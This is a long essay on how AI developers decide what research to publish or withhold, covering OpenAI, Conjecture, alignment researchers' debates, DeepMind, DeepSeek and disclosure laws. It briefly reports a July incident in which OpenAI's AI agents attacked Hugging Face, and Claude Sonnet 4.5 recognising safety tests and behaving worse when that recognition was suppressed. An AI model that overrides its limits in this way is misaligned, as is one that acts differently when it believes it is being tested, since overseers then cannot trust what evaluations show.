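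The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, made the same complaint and also objected to OpenAI's phrase "responsible disclosure". In computer security, the term means that a researcher who finds a flaw tells the manufacturer, waits for a fix, and then publishes. With fake news, there is no manufacturer to fix the problem, and OpenAI had at that point given no date for publication. The EFF wanted academics to have the full model, and feared that other companies would take OpenAI's decision as permission to publish less.

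Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher, was more willing to believe the worry was sincere. He had trained networks to invent product reviews in 2015 and had the same worry then. But he thought GPT-2 was good, ordinary work that dozens of laboratories could match within a month or two, so he could not see what withholding it achieved. One reader pointed out that OpenAI had expected replication and only wanted to gain time for discussion. Lipton replied that a publicity stunt was the wrong way to start a serious discussion.

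OpenAI may have been sincere and also wanted publicity. It later gave academics access and then released the full model with its code, which a company guarding its property would be unlikely to do. This conduct fits the safety explanation better than the critics expected. However, OpenAI arranged the partnerships only after the complaints, and showing the model to reporters before researchers did nothing to reduce misuse. CSET found that people who work on AI policy mostly welcomed the experiment, even though some didn't think this model was especially risky.

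The people responsible have since become less sure of the forecast. Jack Clark, who defended the decision in 2019 and later moved to Anthropic, wrote in an essay quoted by Willison that people who forecast AI risks have "a poor record" of predicting when harms will arrive and how severe they will be. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, called the fear of releasing GPT-2's weights "a misplaced worry", though he credited it with leading OpenAI to release systems gradually and learn from each one. The EFF's fear about publication norms has proved more accurate, although competition would probably have made the big laboratories secretive anyway.

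### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

OpenAI described its next model, GPT-3, in a long 2020 paper that gave its size and architecture, but it kept the weights and sold access to the model. When it announced the service that June, it now gave a business reason as well as a safety reason. It said that selling access would pay for its research, that few people could afford to run such a large model themselves, and that it could cut off anyone who misused the model.

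In February 2023, in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Altman wrote that "we were wrong in our original thinking about openness". OpenAI had once believed it should release everything, and was now working out how to safely share access to its systems and their benefits. This is slightly hard to reconcile with the email OpenAI published a year later, which showed that Sutskever had planned from the beginning to become less open. The two accounts can both be true if the founders disagreed or never settled the question, but each suited OpenAI when it appeared. Altman's change of mind excused the secrecy to the public, and the email helped OpenAI against Musk's lawsuit because it showed he had approved the plan.

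Less than three weeks after Altman's essay, OpenAI released GPT-4. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) has about a hundred pages, including a long account of the model's risks. It contains test results, such as a score around the top tenth of candidates on a simulated bar exam, and shows that OpenAI had predicted some of the model's performance from much smaller ones. About the design it reveals only that GPT-4 is a transformer trained to predict text, on public and licensed data, and then adjusted using human feedback. OpenAI withheld:

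- the architecture, including the model's size
- the hardware and the amount of computing used in training
- how it had put together the dataset
- the training method

The "GPT-4 Technical Report" gave two reasons for withholding the model's design, "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". OpenAI withheld more information than it had for GPT-2 and gave no schedule for releasing it. The report listed competition first, although OpenAI's charter had not mentioned competition when it predicted that the company would publish less.

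### When both reasons favour silence

OpenAI had both safety and competitive reasons to withhold GPT-4's architecture in 2023, so it never had to find out whether either would have been enough alone. Even if it had decided that publishing was perfectly safe, it would still have kept the architecture from Google. It therefore had little need to examine its safety reason carefully, and outsiders could not tell from its silence which reason was decisive.

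One way to separate the safety motive from the competitive one is to ask. Sutskever told James Vincent of The Verge in March 2023 that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", though he expected that to change as models grew more powerful. His answer deserves more weight than the sentence in the report because it was less flattering to OpenAI.

The GPT-4 Technical Report cited competition and safety as reasons for withholding details that included the training method, hardware, amount of computing and dataset. Both reasons could apply to the training method, since an account of it could help a rival or a careless developer build a powerful model. It's harder to see how a criminal would use the name of the hardware, but a rival could use it, along with the amount of computing, to estimate what GPT-4 had cost and how long catching up would take. OpenAI may have had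 a third, unstated reason for withholding details of the dataset, because an exact list of sources would have been useful to any author or newspaper that wanted to sue for copyright infringement.

A fear of misuse should fade once anyone can download a better model. OpenAI released GPT-2 in full after nine months. It removed GPT-4 from ChatGPT in 2025 and a few months later released a free, downloadable model that beat GPT-4 on many tests. Yet it doesn't appear to have published GPT-4's design, so safety is probably not why it still withholds the details.

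### Open weights in 2025

In January 2025 Altman told Reddit users that he personally thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source, though he said not all his colleagues agreed. Chinese companies had begun giving away strong models. That August OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, under a licence that lets anyone modify and sell them. It also published their architecture, but not their training data or training code.

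Before the release, OpenAI's researchers tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could by training it further on biology and hacking tasks, as an attacker might (Wallace et al., 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). The resulting model still fell short of OpenAI's "High" risk level, and in biology it was only slightly more capable than open models from other developers. This was a better safety case than the one for GPT-2, because OpenAI tested for the misuse it feared before release and published the method, so other developers could run the same test.

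Altman said he wanted the world to build on open AI made in the United States. OpenAI had withheld GPT-4's design partly because of competition, but now competition gave it a reason to publish, because rivals were winning users by giving models away. OpenAI kept its strongest models closed, so releasing weaker ones did not threaten its lead.

### What OpenAI discloses in 2026

OpenAI now publishes a lot about safety. Its researchers have a blog for alignment work that is too early or too narrow for a full paper and would otherwise have stayed unpublished. OpenAI's *Hello World* compares the blog to a lab notebook. Its posts are close to the rough notes that MIRI's readers used to ask for.

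In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach "Critical", the highest level of cybersecurity risk in its own framework. OpenAI also reported that it had paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until late August, so it gave up some of its lead to take precautions. It limits who can use the model's full hacking abilities. These disclosures cover what Astra can do and how OpenAI restricts it, but OpenAI keeps private the design details an outsider would need to rebuild it.

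The month before, OpenAI published a technical report on a July incident in which its own AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts other developers' models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, a safety laboratory, published their own reports the same day. Hugging Face had already announced the attack, so OpenAI was deciding how much to explain. But a detailed account of one's own failure is embarrassing, and a company that cared only about its image would have kept it short. In October OpenAI also published 722 mathematics manuscripts by a model it has not released, which shows how much of a system's output it can publish without disclosing the design.

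*Our principles*, which Altman published in April 2026, contains nothing about publishing research. Openness now means putting "truly general AI in the hands of as many people as possible". This is fairly close to how Sutskever explained OpenAI's name in 2016.

### Whether safety findings can replace designs

Safety findings warn people better than designs do. A hospital protecting its network needs to know that a model is good at breaking into networks, which it couldn't learn from the model's architecture. Other developers can use an incident report to check their own systems for the same weakness. In these respects, the charter's promise to do less ordinary publishing and share more safety work was a reasonable exchange, and OpenAI has kept a good part of it.

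To check OpenAI's claims, outsiders need access to the system more than they need its design. Hibbard wanted designs published so that many people could look for flaws, but the architecture of a large neural network reveals little about how it will behave. The researchers at Cornell and Middlebury learned what they did by using GPT-2, not by studying its code. Outside reports like METR's are therefore more useful for checking claims than another document from OpenAI. Open weights are better still, since researchers can look inside the model and retrain it without asking permission, although anyone else can do the same.

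The serious omissions are the data and the training method. Without them, outsiders may be able to measure how often a model misbehaves but not find out why. The cause could be something in its training text or something that training rewarded by accident, and another developer needs to know which in order to avoid the same problem. Without the data, outsiders also can't tell whether a model scored well on a safety test because it is safe or because it had seen the test before.

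OpenAI could close much of this gap without publishing those details. In the GPT-4 report, it said it planned to give more technical information to third parties who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. It could let such third parties examine the training records behind each safety claim and publish their conclusions, including any disagreement. Some laws now require developers to disclose parts of their safety work, but OpenAI still chooses most of what outsiders learn about how it trains a model.

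## Conjecture's sharing rules and the dispute over publishing alignment research

In 2021 former MIRI researchers still disagreed about how strict the institute's secrecy rules had been a few years earlier. Conjecture, a small alignment research company in London, made that kind of dispute less likely by publishing its own rules, the *Internal Infohazard Policy*, on 29 July 2022. Some alignment researchers had wanted such rules for a while. LessWrong's index of posts, *Information Hazards*, lists Vanessa Kosoy's September 2020 call for an AI infohazard policy.

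### From EleutherAI to Conjecture

Conjecture introduced itself in April 2022 as a startup founded by Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour, with money from several well-known technology investors. Many of its first staff came from EleutherAI, an online group that Leahy, Black and Leo Gao had started in 2020 to build an open copy of GPT-3. EleutherAI had released a series of language models, most recently one with 20 billion parameters in February 2022. People asked why some of the same researchers now planned to keep their models and results private by default.

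The founders replied that they had thought carefully before releasing EleutherAI's models. They believed the danger came from people knowing that large language models were possible and improved predictably with size, and that OpenAI had already revealed both. So they expected that giving researchers the weights would help alignment more than it would bring AGI closer. They added that EleutherAI had never promised to release everything, and would not release a model larger or better than any other.

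This distinction between copying a known system and revealing a new one is reasonable, but it covers only the danger of AGI arriving sooner, not the spam and fake news that worried OpenAI in 2019.

Leahy wanted the new policy to get people to spread information deliberately, because nobody can take it back afterwards. He said the policy was not meant to make publishing as hard as possible. He also found it awkward to handle a dangerous idea in an open community, where anyone might be reading.

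Conjecture expected to have such ideas. Its founders thought that poor alignment was one of the main limits on the usefulness of existing models, and that progress on alignment could therefore easily make them more capable. Loosemore had given a similar reason for keeping his design private.

### The three levels

Conjecture defined an infohazard as information that could speed up the arrival of AGI. Its policy did not cover information that was merely embarrassing. Each project was assigned one of three sharing levels.

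| Level | Who may know | How a project moves to the next level |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | People on a written list, who may include outsiders | Everyone in the project and the infohazard coordinator must agree to make it private |
| Private | Named groups, such as Conjecture and Redwood Research | Everyone in the project must agree to make it public, and so must a strong majority of trusted outside researchers |
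| Public | Anyone | None |

Leahy was the coordinator and knew every secret. Any member of staff could ask him to make a new project secret, and he had to agree unless he could show that the request was too complicated to accept immediately. Any project that could conceivably make AI more capable was supposed to start as a secret. When the policy came out, Conjecture was still recruiting the outside researchers and was considering Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, among others.

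Making a project more restricted was harder to justify. Conjecture advised against making public information private, because people would already have copies. If the information was dangerous enough to withdraw, the project should become secret. Whoever proposed the change had to persuade the coordinator, and usually the project's leader, without attracting attention.

Exceptions worked through a "whitelist". Everything related to a secret project was secret unless the people who knew the secret agreed in writing to share a particular part, which then became private. For example, a team with a faster way to train networks might tell colleagues how much computing power it needed, but not what it was for.

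A team could also let in another person. Someone in the project would first ask its leader, then tell the other members and give them a chance to object. If anyone objected, Leahy decided. He could also refuse someone the whole team wanted, though he was expected to do so only if he knew something they didn't.

Staff signed nondisclosure agreements, and Conjecture would dismiss anyone who deliberately leaked a secret, including its leaders. Leahy decided whether a leak was deliberate. If he was the suspect, the next person in a fixed line of succession decided. Conjecture treated accidental leaks differently and wanted staff to report them quickly.

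Conjecture gave five examples of likely infohazards. The first three were code, techniques and specific theories that make networks train faster. The other two were much stricter and barred staff from revealing that Conjecture was using a published technique for faster training, or even that it was interested in one. Conjecture's interest could persuade others that the technique was worth trying.

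### Whether the rules were workable

The case for sharing secrets with small groups rather than the whole company rested on a calculation. If each of 30 employees has a 95 percent chance of keeping all the company's secrets, and they act independently, the chance that all of them do is 0.95 to the power of 30, or about 21 percent. For a group of five, it is about 77 percent.

The same arithmetic counts against the rule that everyone must agree before a secret becomes private. If each member of a ten-person project has a 95 percent chance of agreeing, the chance that all ten agree is only about 60 percent. A commenter on Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* noticed the general problem that restrictions on a secret get harder to relax as more people learn it. A widely shared secret is also more likely to have leaked already, so the rule makes secrecy hardest to lift when it is least useful.

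Another reader preferred to have one person make each decision, and expected outside reviewers to take months over something that should take days. This reader suggested deadlines for the coordinator, such as answering requests to share a private project the same day. The reader also worried that Leahy would have nobody to discuss strategy with, because only he knew everything, and suggested that a second person should know all the secrets. The added risk of a leak would have been small, and Leahy would have had someone to correct him.

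A more basic complaint was that the policy described a procedure but gave little help in deciding what was dangerous. Apart from the five examples, it left that judgment to the project leaders and Leahy. The procedure is still useful because it makes someone consider the danger before anything is shared, but two careful groups could follow it and publish completely different things.

The policy fits a safety motive fairly well, though Conjecture had investors and code that trains networks faster is commercially valuable. A company guarding its property would not normally give outside alignment researchers a say in whether to release it, or share secrets with another laboratory that might use them. Conjecture hoped that groups with similar rules could talk to one another more freely.

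Conjecture also considered how secrecy would affect its staff. Employees could tell others that they had a secret project but nothing more, which is the rule Jessica Taylor wished MIRI had used. Two employees volunteered as confidants. The company considered adding a trusted friend to a secret project, who would know roughly what it was about but not the details. But it promised none of this. It also preferred not to employ people who had difficulty keeping secrets, which gave employees who were struggling a reason to hide it.

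### What became of Conjecture

One reader asked for a report on the policy after six months, and noted that Conjecture might struggle to write one without leaking something. Outsiders still have little evidence for judging the policy. In 2023 a researcher who knew the company's public work thought only a few of its posts were as good as he had expected. He listed several possible causes, including the secrecy, the usual troubles of a startup, and the difficulty of the research, but had no way to tell which was responsible.

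In March 2026 Leahy announced that Conjecture was closing. Like MIRI, he has moved from private research to public advocacy, and he is now US director of ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants governments to ban superintelligent AI. ControlAI has briefed more than 100 members of Congress and their staff since mid-2025.

The policy had a line of succession in case Leahy left, but the published version has no rule for what happens to the secrets if the company closes. Conjecture pointed out that a secret is easier to keep for a month than for ten years. Its former staff may still have to keep their secrets, with no coordinator to ask when they are unsure and no outside reviewers who could release them.

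### Leake's case for silence

Conjecture applied its rules to its own staff and collaborators. Tamsin Leake, founder of the alignment group Orthogonal, wanted nearly everyone in the field to be more secretive than those rules required. In a LessWrong post, she asked people to stop publishing ideas and research about AI, and to share them only in private with alignment researchers they trusted.

Leake argued that alignment is a race. Researchers have to solve it before someone builds a superintelligence without it, and how soon they do so doesn't otherwise matter. A result that helps both sides is therefore harmful if it helps capability research more. Leake thought that almost every result would help capability research more, because that field has far more people and money. She also thought that any design for an aligned AI was only a few changes away from a design for an unaligned one.

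Leake added that alignment takes more sequential work, in which each step has to wait for the one before, so extra people can't shorten it much. Suppose alignment needs twelve more years of such work and capability research needs ten. If a paper saves alignment researchers one year and capability researchers two, alignment then needs eleven years and capability research eight. The paper has sped up alignment but increased its lag from two years to three.

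The arithmetic is right, but secrecy does the most damage to sequential work, because researchers need to know the last step before they can take the next. When twenty people work in private, each may spend years repeating the same early steps, and the work then takes much longer than twelve years. Leake accepted that secrecy would make alignment harder, but thought it would still be better than letting people publish as they did. That could be true if a trusted group shared everything internally, but she admitted that nobody had set up a way to do this. She advised people to keep their ideas to themselves until someone did, or to stop thinking about AI if they found that too difficult.

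She also rejected the excuse that an idea was already public. Few people may be paying attention to a published idea, so mentioning it again may do harm. Conjecture hid its interest in published techniques for the same reason. The argument is sound for an obscure paper whose method works, but applying it to every idea about AI would rule out most conversation on the subject.

### The replies to Leake

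Gao, Leahy's former colleague from EleutherAI, sympathised with being careful but thought Leake greatly overestimated how much a stray idea helps capabilities research. He wrote that good capability ideas are hard to come up with, and that even someone who has one will struggle to convince other researchers, because they are busy with their own ideas and have learned to ignore untested ones. In his view, the valuable thing is knowing which ideas are correct. He also thought that people who are afraid to discuss capabilities become afraid to think about them, and so understand less about the systems they want to make safe.

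Another researcher agreed, noting that many clever ideas in the history of deep learning had turned out to be useless. But he would reconsider publishing a trick that made training cheaper if experiments had shown that it worked. This gives a clearer test than Leake's. A company can immediately use a technique with a measured gain in training speed, but it usually can't do that with a new way of thinking about goals. The test would cover the code and techniques on Conjecture's list, but most theories could still be published.

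A third critic asked who would count as a trusted alignment researcher, and suspected that people would draw the boundary to suit themselves. He also asked where the ban should stop, since music generators also bring money into AI, and Charles Babbage did too, in a sense. LessWrong's Oliver Habryka defended part of Leake's case. He said that methods for making an AI do what its developer wants in the short term also make it easier to sell, which attracts investment and speeds up the development of dangerous systems. This is a serious point because it holds even if nobody learns a secret from a paper. But it applies mainly to research that improves products, which much alignment theory has never done.

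### Byrnes's rule

A separate LessWrong post, satirically titled "I would have solved alignment, but I was worried that would advance timelines", argued that people worried about AI risk were giving up too much to avoid speeding up AGI. It said that if they refuse to join the leading companies, those companies will still exist but employ fewer people who care about safety. If they hide their alignment research, everyone else's will go more slowly, and whoever builds AGI may lack a result that turns out to be essential.

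The post's author went further in the comments, saying that most people would do more good if they stopped thinking about timelines altogether. He thought fear distorted their judgment. They doubt that an AI researcher who warns about risk will do much good, he said, because the effect is indirect, but they readily believe that a single paper will bring disaster closer, which is just as indirect.

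Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who had commented on a draft of Conjecture's policy, agreed with many of its points but not with that advice. More time before AGI means more time for safety research, so losing that time is harmful. Some actions do a lot of good and lose very little time, while others lose a lot of time for little good, and a person who refuses to consider timelines can't tell them apart. Byrnes was right about this, and the warning about fear is still useful to anyone weighing an action's benefits against the time it loses, as he recommended.

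Byrnes also would not publish an important idea about how intelligence works if people would have to discover it on the way to AGI, assuming it is true. He would keep thinking about it privately, including what it means for safety, until someone else published it. Then he could openly discuss the work that depends on it.

Byrnes's rule has an advantage over MIRI's nondisclosure by default: secrecy ends when the idea becomes public, whereas MIRI's policy had no obvious end. Keeping the idea secret until then prevents some early safety research by other people, but it doesn't bring AGI any closer, and it gives the researcher a head start on the safety work.

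But the other discoverer may not publish. Waiting for publication was reasonable when researchers at the large companies routinely described their best methods. Today, a company that finds the idea may build it into a model and reveal nothing, and the alignment researcher could stay silent for years to protect a secret that the leading developers already have. Someone following the rule therefore needs to watch what new models can do as well as what is published, and guess when everyone who could use the idea already knows it.

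Byrnes did not apply the rule to everything. He published other work when he thought the benefits were greater. He found these decisions "super annoying and stressful" and expected never to know whether he had made the right ones, but he still preferred deciding case by case to a blanket policy.

In December 2023, Thane Ruthenis proposed a stricter rule, that researchers should not pass on results they hear from one another if others in the field would consider them dangerous. A critic objected that if Alice told him about her work and Bob thought it dangerous, the critic would have to keep quiet about it even if he and Alice both disagreed with Bob. In a field where some people consider nearly every idea dangerous, the most worried person would decide which results everyone else could pass on.

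### Interpretability as a test

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained model, is a good test of these arguments because understanding a system may help an engineer improve it. Leake gave it as an example of research to keep private because she thought OpenAI would use any insight to move faster. Gao's supporter thought people might well be publishing too freely in this field, but noted that little had come of it. Most capability progress has come from larger models, more data, and trial and error, none of which requires knowing what the parts of a network do.

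At least one interpretability result has clearly helped capability research. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic published a study of "induction heads", parts of a transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict that whatever followed it then will follow it again. The researchers argued that this mechanism accounts for much of a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt.

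Later that year, a group based mainly at Stanford was trying to improve state space models, an alternative to the transformer that needs less computing power for long texts. The group made a simple test from the induction-head pattern and a similar test of memory. Existing state space models did badly on them. The researchers then designed a new layer, H3, that could do both tasks. A model that combined H3 with a few transformer components predicted web text slightly better than an ordinary transformer of the same size. Mamba, a better-known successor that built on H3, was also evaluated with an induction-head test. Nvidia and other companies have since put Mamba layers in their language models.

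The worry has some basis, since the Anthropic paper gave designers a goal and they met it within a year. But researchers had used similar memory tests since at least 2016, so the Stanford group might well have found the weakness anyway. The gain was also mostly in efficiency.

Byrnes's rule would not have settled whether to publish the paper. Nobody has to know about induction heads to build a powerful transformer, because training produces them automatically. The knowledge mattered to people designing something other than a transformer, and the authors could hardly have predicted who those people would be.

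Publication has also benefited safety. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, its researchers found internal signs that the model recognised some of the tests as tests. When they suppressed those signs, the model sometimes behaved worse. A developer who looked only at the model's answers would have overestimated its safety. Other developers can look for the same problem because the general methods are public.

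None of the largest interpretability groups has adopted anything like Leake's advice. At the start of 2026 they were publishing methods and tools as well as findings, and they appear to have continued. Anthropic has described how to trace some of the steps Claude takes to reach an answer, and helped release free software that does this for small open-weight models. In late 2025 Google DeepMind released a large set of tools for looking inside its open Gemma 3 models, and OpenAI published a way to train small models whose workings are easier to follow.

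These companies still keep the weights of their strongest models private, so outsiders can copy the methods but can't repeat the studies of those models. They also choose which findings to release. If an interpretability team discovered a way to train a model at half the cost, its employer would have a strong reason to use the discovery without publishing it. The public papers are therefore probably less useful for capability research than the field's research as a whole.

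## Google DeepMind, DeepSeek and the disclosure laws

Google DeepMind has released tools for looking inside its open models, but by 2025 it had made it much harder for its staff to publish commercially useful research. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, gives its models away and explains in papers how it trained them. The two firms compete for some of the same users, but each seems to think its own policy is good for business, and both may be right. Neither is entirely free to choose any longer, because California, New York and the European Union have passed laws on what AI developers must disclose.

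### Google DeepMind's review of papers

In 2017 Google published the design of the transformer, which OpenAI and others then used to build their chatbots. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, had become reluctant to share such work. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), the newspaper cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists, who described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy and said the aim was to protect the company's edge. *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) reported that researchers needed several approvals to publish and that certain papers had to wait six months. Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* repeats a current researcher's remark: "I cannot imagine us putting out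 the Transformer paper for general use now."

The six-month wait supports the scientists' account of the motive, because a fixed delay suits a company that wants a head start. If DeepMind mainly feared misuse, it would have reason to hold a paper until somebody had built a defence or shown that the method was harmless, which might take a month or ten years. A six-month wait is also fairly mild, since MIRI's policy of withholding research by default had no end date and OpenAI still hasn't published GPT-4's design.

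DeepMind blocked some papers entirely. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that this applied to sensitive information about Gemini, Google's family of AI models. According to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers also said the company had held back work in which Google's own models performed worse, and research on weaknesses in OpenAI's. Results in which Gemini loses would not show a competitor how to build it, so hiding them protects Google's reputation more than its lead. It also distorts the published record. Suppose researchers run ten fair comparisons, Gemini wins five, and the company releases only those five. Every published result is accurate, but a reader will conclude that Gemini always wins.

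Google DeepMind told the Financial Times that its policy updates would still let its teams publish and contribute to the field. Someone close to the company denied that it blocks papers on security flaws, and said it publishes them after giving the affected firm a chance to fix the flaws. Both statements are consistent with the scientists' accounts of delays.

One former scientist told the newspaper that being unable to publish can kill a researcher's career. Employers hire researchers largely for their papers, and they can't read another company's internal reports. Six months is also long enough for another laboratory to find the same result and take the credit. Bostrom had supposed that the most capable young researchers would prefer employers who let them publish. If he was right, DeepMind will lose some of them unless its competitors are just as secretive.

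### Changes at DeepMind since 2025

Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian startup Iris.ai, doubted that DeepMind would now release a project like AlphaFold so readily. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, and more than two million researchers have used its second version. A protein model is not much use to anyone building a chatbot, so the reported policy gave DeepMind little reason to withhold one. But the company has moved people away from that kind of work, which could reduce what it publishes even without a rule against publishing. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that most of the original AlphaFold authors had changed jobs within the company over the previous year, according to PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team*.

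In August 2026 Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, stopped running the laboratory day to day and became chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind loses both its CEO and chief scientist* reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu took over frontier research and the development of Gemini. Google does not appear to have announced, before or since, that it would relax its review of papers.

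That autumn, some of DeepMind's British staff found that their contracts barred them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives. Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had just quit over Google's military work, published the clause from an agreement he signed in 2024. According to International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag*, Google said in early November that new contracts would no longer restrict people after they left, and an executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against leavers. Existing contracts did not change. British law already voids any term that stops a worker from making certain disclosures in the public interest, but one employee told The Washington Post that an unenforceable clause can still intimidate people.

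The clause matters more because of the review. Much of what outsiders know about MIRI's secrecy comes from former employees. If a company controls both its researchers' papers and what they may say after leaving, outsiders lose the most obvious way to find out whether the papers omit anything important.

### What DeepSeek publishes

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. OpenAI had shown a model of this kind four months earlier but had not explained how it trained the model. DeepSeek published a paper on R1's training method and released the weights under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them.

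The method begins with a simpler model, R1-Zero, which learned to reason by trial and error, without human examples of reasoning. For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, and a program scores them by fixed rules, such as whether the final number is correct. Training makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Suppose the model tries a problem eight times and gets two right, for one point each. The average score is 0.25, and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is about 0.43. Each right answer gets a weight of (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about 1.7, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.43, or about −0.6.

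A competent programmer could implement that procedure from the paper, which was not possible with the "proprietary adaptation" that Voss mentioned in 2002.

R1-Zero reasoned well, but its writing was hard to read and mixed languages. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company fixed this in the full model:

1. It collected thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational style and trained the model on them.
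2. It repeated the trial-and-error training on reasoning problems, with an added reward for keeping to one language.
3. It had the model produce many answers, kept the best, mixed them with material on other subjects, and trained on the result, about 800,000 samples.
4. It ran another round of trial and error on all kinds of requests, to make the model more helpful and less harmful.

The last round used a neural network to judge answers, because no fixed rule can score helpfulness. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated, explains that this was feasible only once the earlier stages had made the model's reasoning solid. Readers of the R1 paper could therefore discuss both the stages and why their order mattered.

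DeepSeek did not release R1's training data or full training code. Within days of the model's release, Hugging Face started the Open-R1 project to rebuild both. Outsiders could run R1, change it and imitate its training, but could not repeat the training exactly.

### What peer review added

In September 2025 Nature published a revised version of the paper after eight specialists had reviewed it. Few if any leading language models had been peer-reviewed before. The referees asked for more detail about the data and safety, and DeepSeek supplied some of it. Nature also published the correspondence, so readers can see which questions the authors found difficult.

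The referees asked whether DeepSeek had trained R1 on the output of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek replied that it had not copied OpenAI's reasoning examples, but that the underlying model had learned from web pages, some of which contained text by other AI systems. The answer is plausible, but the referees could not search the data to check it. Peer review made DeepSeek give a definite answer in public, which is useful if contrary evidence ever appears.

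The new version also reported that DeepSeek used about 147,000 hours of processor time for R1, which comes to $294,000 at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The underlying model, V3, had cost about $5.6 million on the same assumption. These figures leave out salaries and earlier experiments, so they don't show what it would cost a new company to get as far. But a rival can use them to estimate roughly what it would cost to copy the step from V3 to R1. OpenAI would not reveal comparable figures for GPT-4.

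DeepSeek's 2026 releases seem to follow the same pattern of open weights and closed data, which is now usual for such companies. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases in August and found that none came with the account of its data that the Open Source Initiative, a standards body, asks for. A public consortium in Switzerland has shown that fuller disclosure is possible by releasing its model's weights, data and training code, but it used public supercomputers and had no data advantage to protect.

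### Why a follower gives its work away

A company loses less by publishing when it is behind. The leaders probably know most of its methods already, so publishing mostly helps companies further back. Mozilla estimates that open models trail the best closed ones by about four months, and a leader that published everything would give up that lead.

The follower also has more to gain. Customers who would not send private documents to a little-known Chinese company can run its model on their own computers, and programmers who build on the model have a reason to use the next version. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that secrecy gives only temporary protection in a fast-moving field and that publishing helps attract talented people. Google, which was in a different position, reached the opposite conclusion.

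If commercial position explains DeepSeek's policy, the company will publish less when it takes the lead or when its revenue depends on exclusive models, as OpenAI did. Liang may be committed enough to openness to keep publishing anyway, but nobody can tell while openness is also in the company's interest.

DeepSeek can't withdraw weights that people have downloaded, so everyone else bears some of the risk. But the weights also let researchers anywhere study the internals of a reasoning model, which OpenAI did not allow with its own.

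### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford and other universities have tried to measure how open the companies are in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 cover what went into a company's main model, such as data and computing power; 30 cover the model and its release, including its size, abilities and risks; and 36 cover how people use it and what the company does about problems. The team asked companies to report on themselves, gathered the information itself for six that did not, and let companies discuss their scores. One of the lead authors joined Google in October 2025, after the team had settled the scores.

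| Edition | Companies scored | Mean score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

IBM scored 95. The image company Midjourney and Elon Musk's xAI scored 14 each, and Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* notes that they shared nothing about their data or their models' risks. The 2025 edition was still the latest in October 2026. That month, Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) advised caution in interpreting the drop from 58 to 40 points because the criteria had changed.

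That advice is sound, because the team replaced many indicators and made others harder to satisfy. It also added four companies, which scored 32, 26, 14 and 14. Without them the mean would have been about 49, so roughly half of the fall from 2024 comes from adding them. Some of the rest reflects a real decline in disclosure. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing and energy it used in training, but a year later it no longer did. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report dropped from 74 percent to 30 percent. Meta's score fell by 29 points and OpenAI's by 14.

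Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave DeepSeek a score of 32, below Google, even though anybody can download R1 and count its parameters, while Google scored nothing on the indicators for basic information about the model. The index gives one point for releasing a model's weights, the same as for publishing a log of changes. It measures how many subjects a company is open about, and is a poor guide to whether an outsider could rebuild the system. It is well suited to a customer deciding whom to trust with medical records, who may care more about the data-retention policy than the architecture.

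No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests, which is the finding most relevant to safety. Wan and colleagues did not expect market forces to fix many of these gaps and thought governments might need to intervene.

### What California and New York require

Voluntary promises about safety information had already proved unreliable. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, a short document on a model's tests and risks. On 2 April it said one was "forthcoming", but a week later the card still hadn't appeared, according to Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025). Google published one later that month. British lawmakers still accused it of a breach of trust over the delay (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust*). A model card gives rivals little help, so haste probably explains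 the delay better than concern about competitors does.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes some disclosure compulsory. It covers "frontier developers", who train models with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and puts heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework that explains how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use only internally, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

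Developers must also publish a report with each new or substantially changed model. According to the law firm ZwillGen, every report must give the developer's website and a way to contact it, along with the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and say whether outside evaluators took part. A company could comply in full without revealing its model's size, architecture, data or training method.

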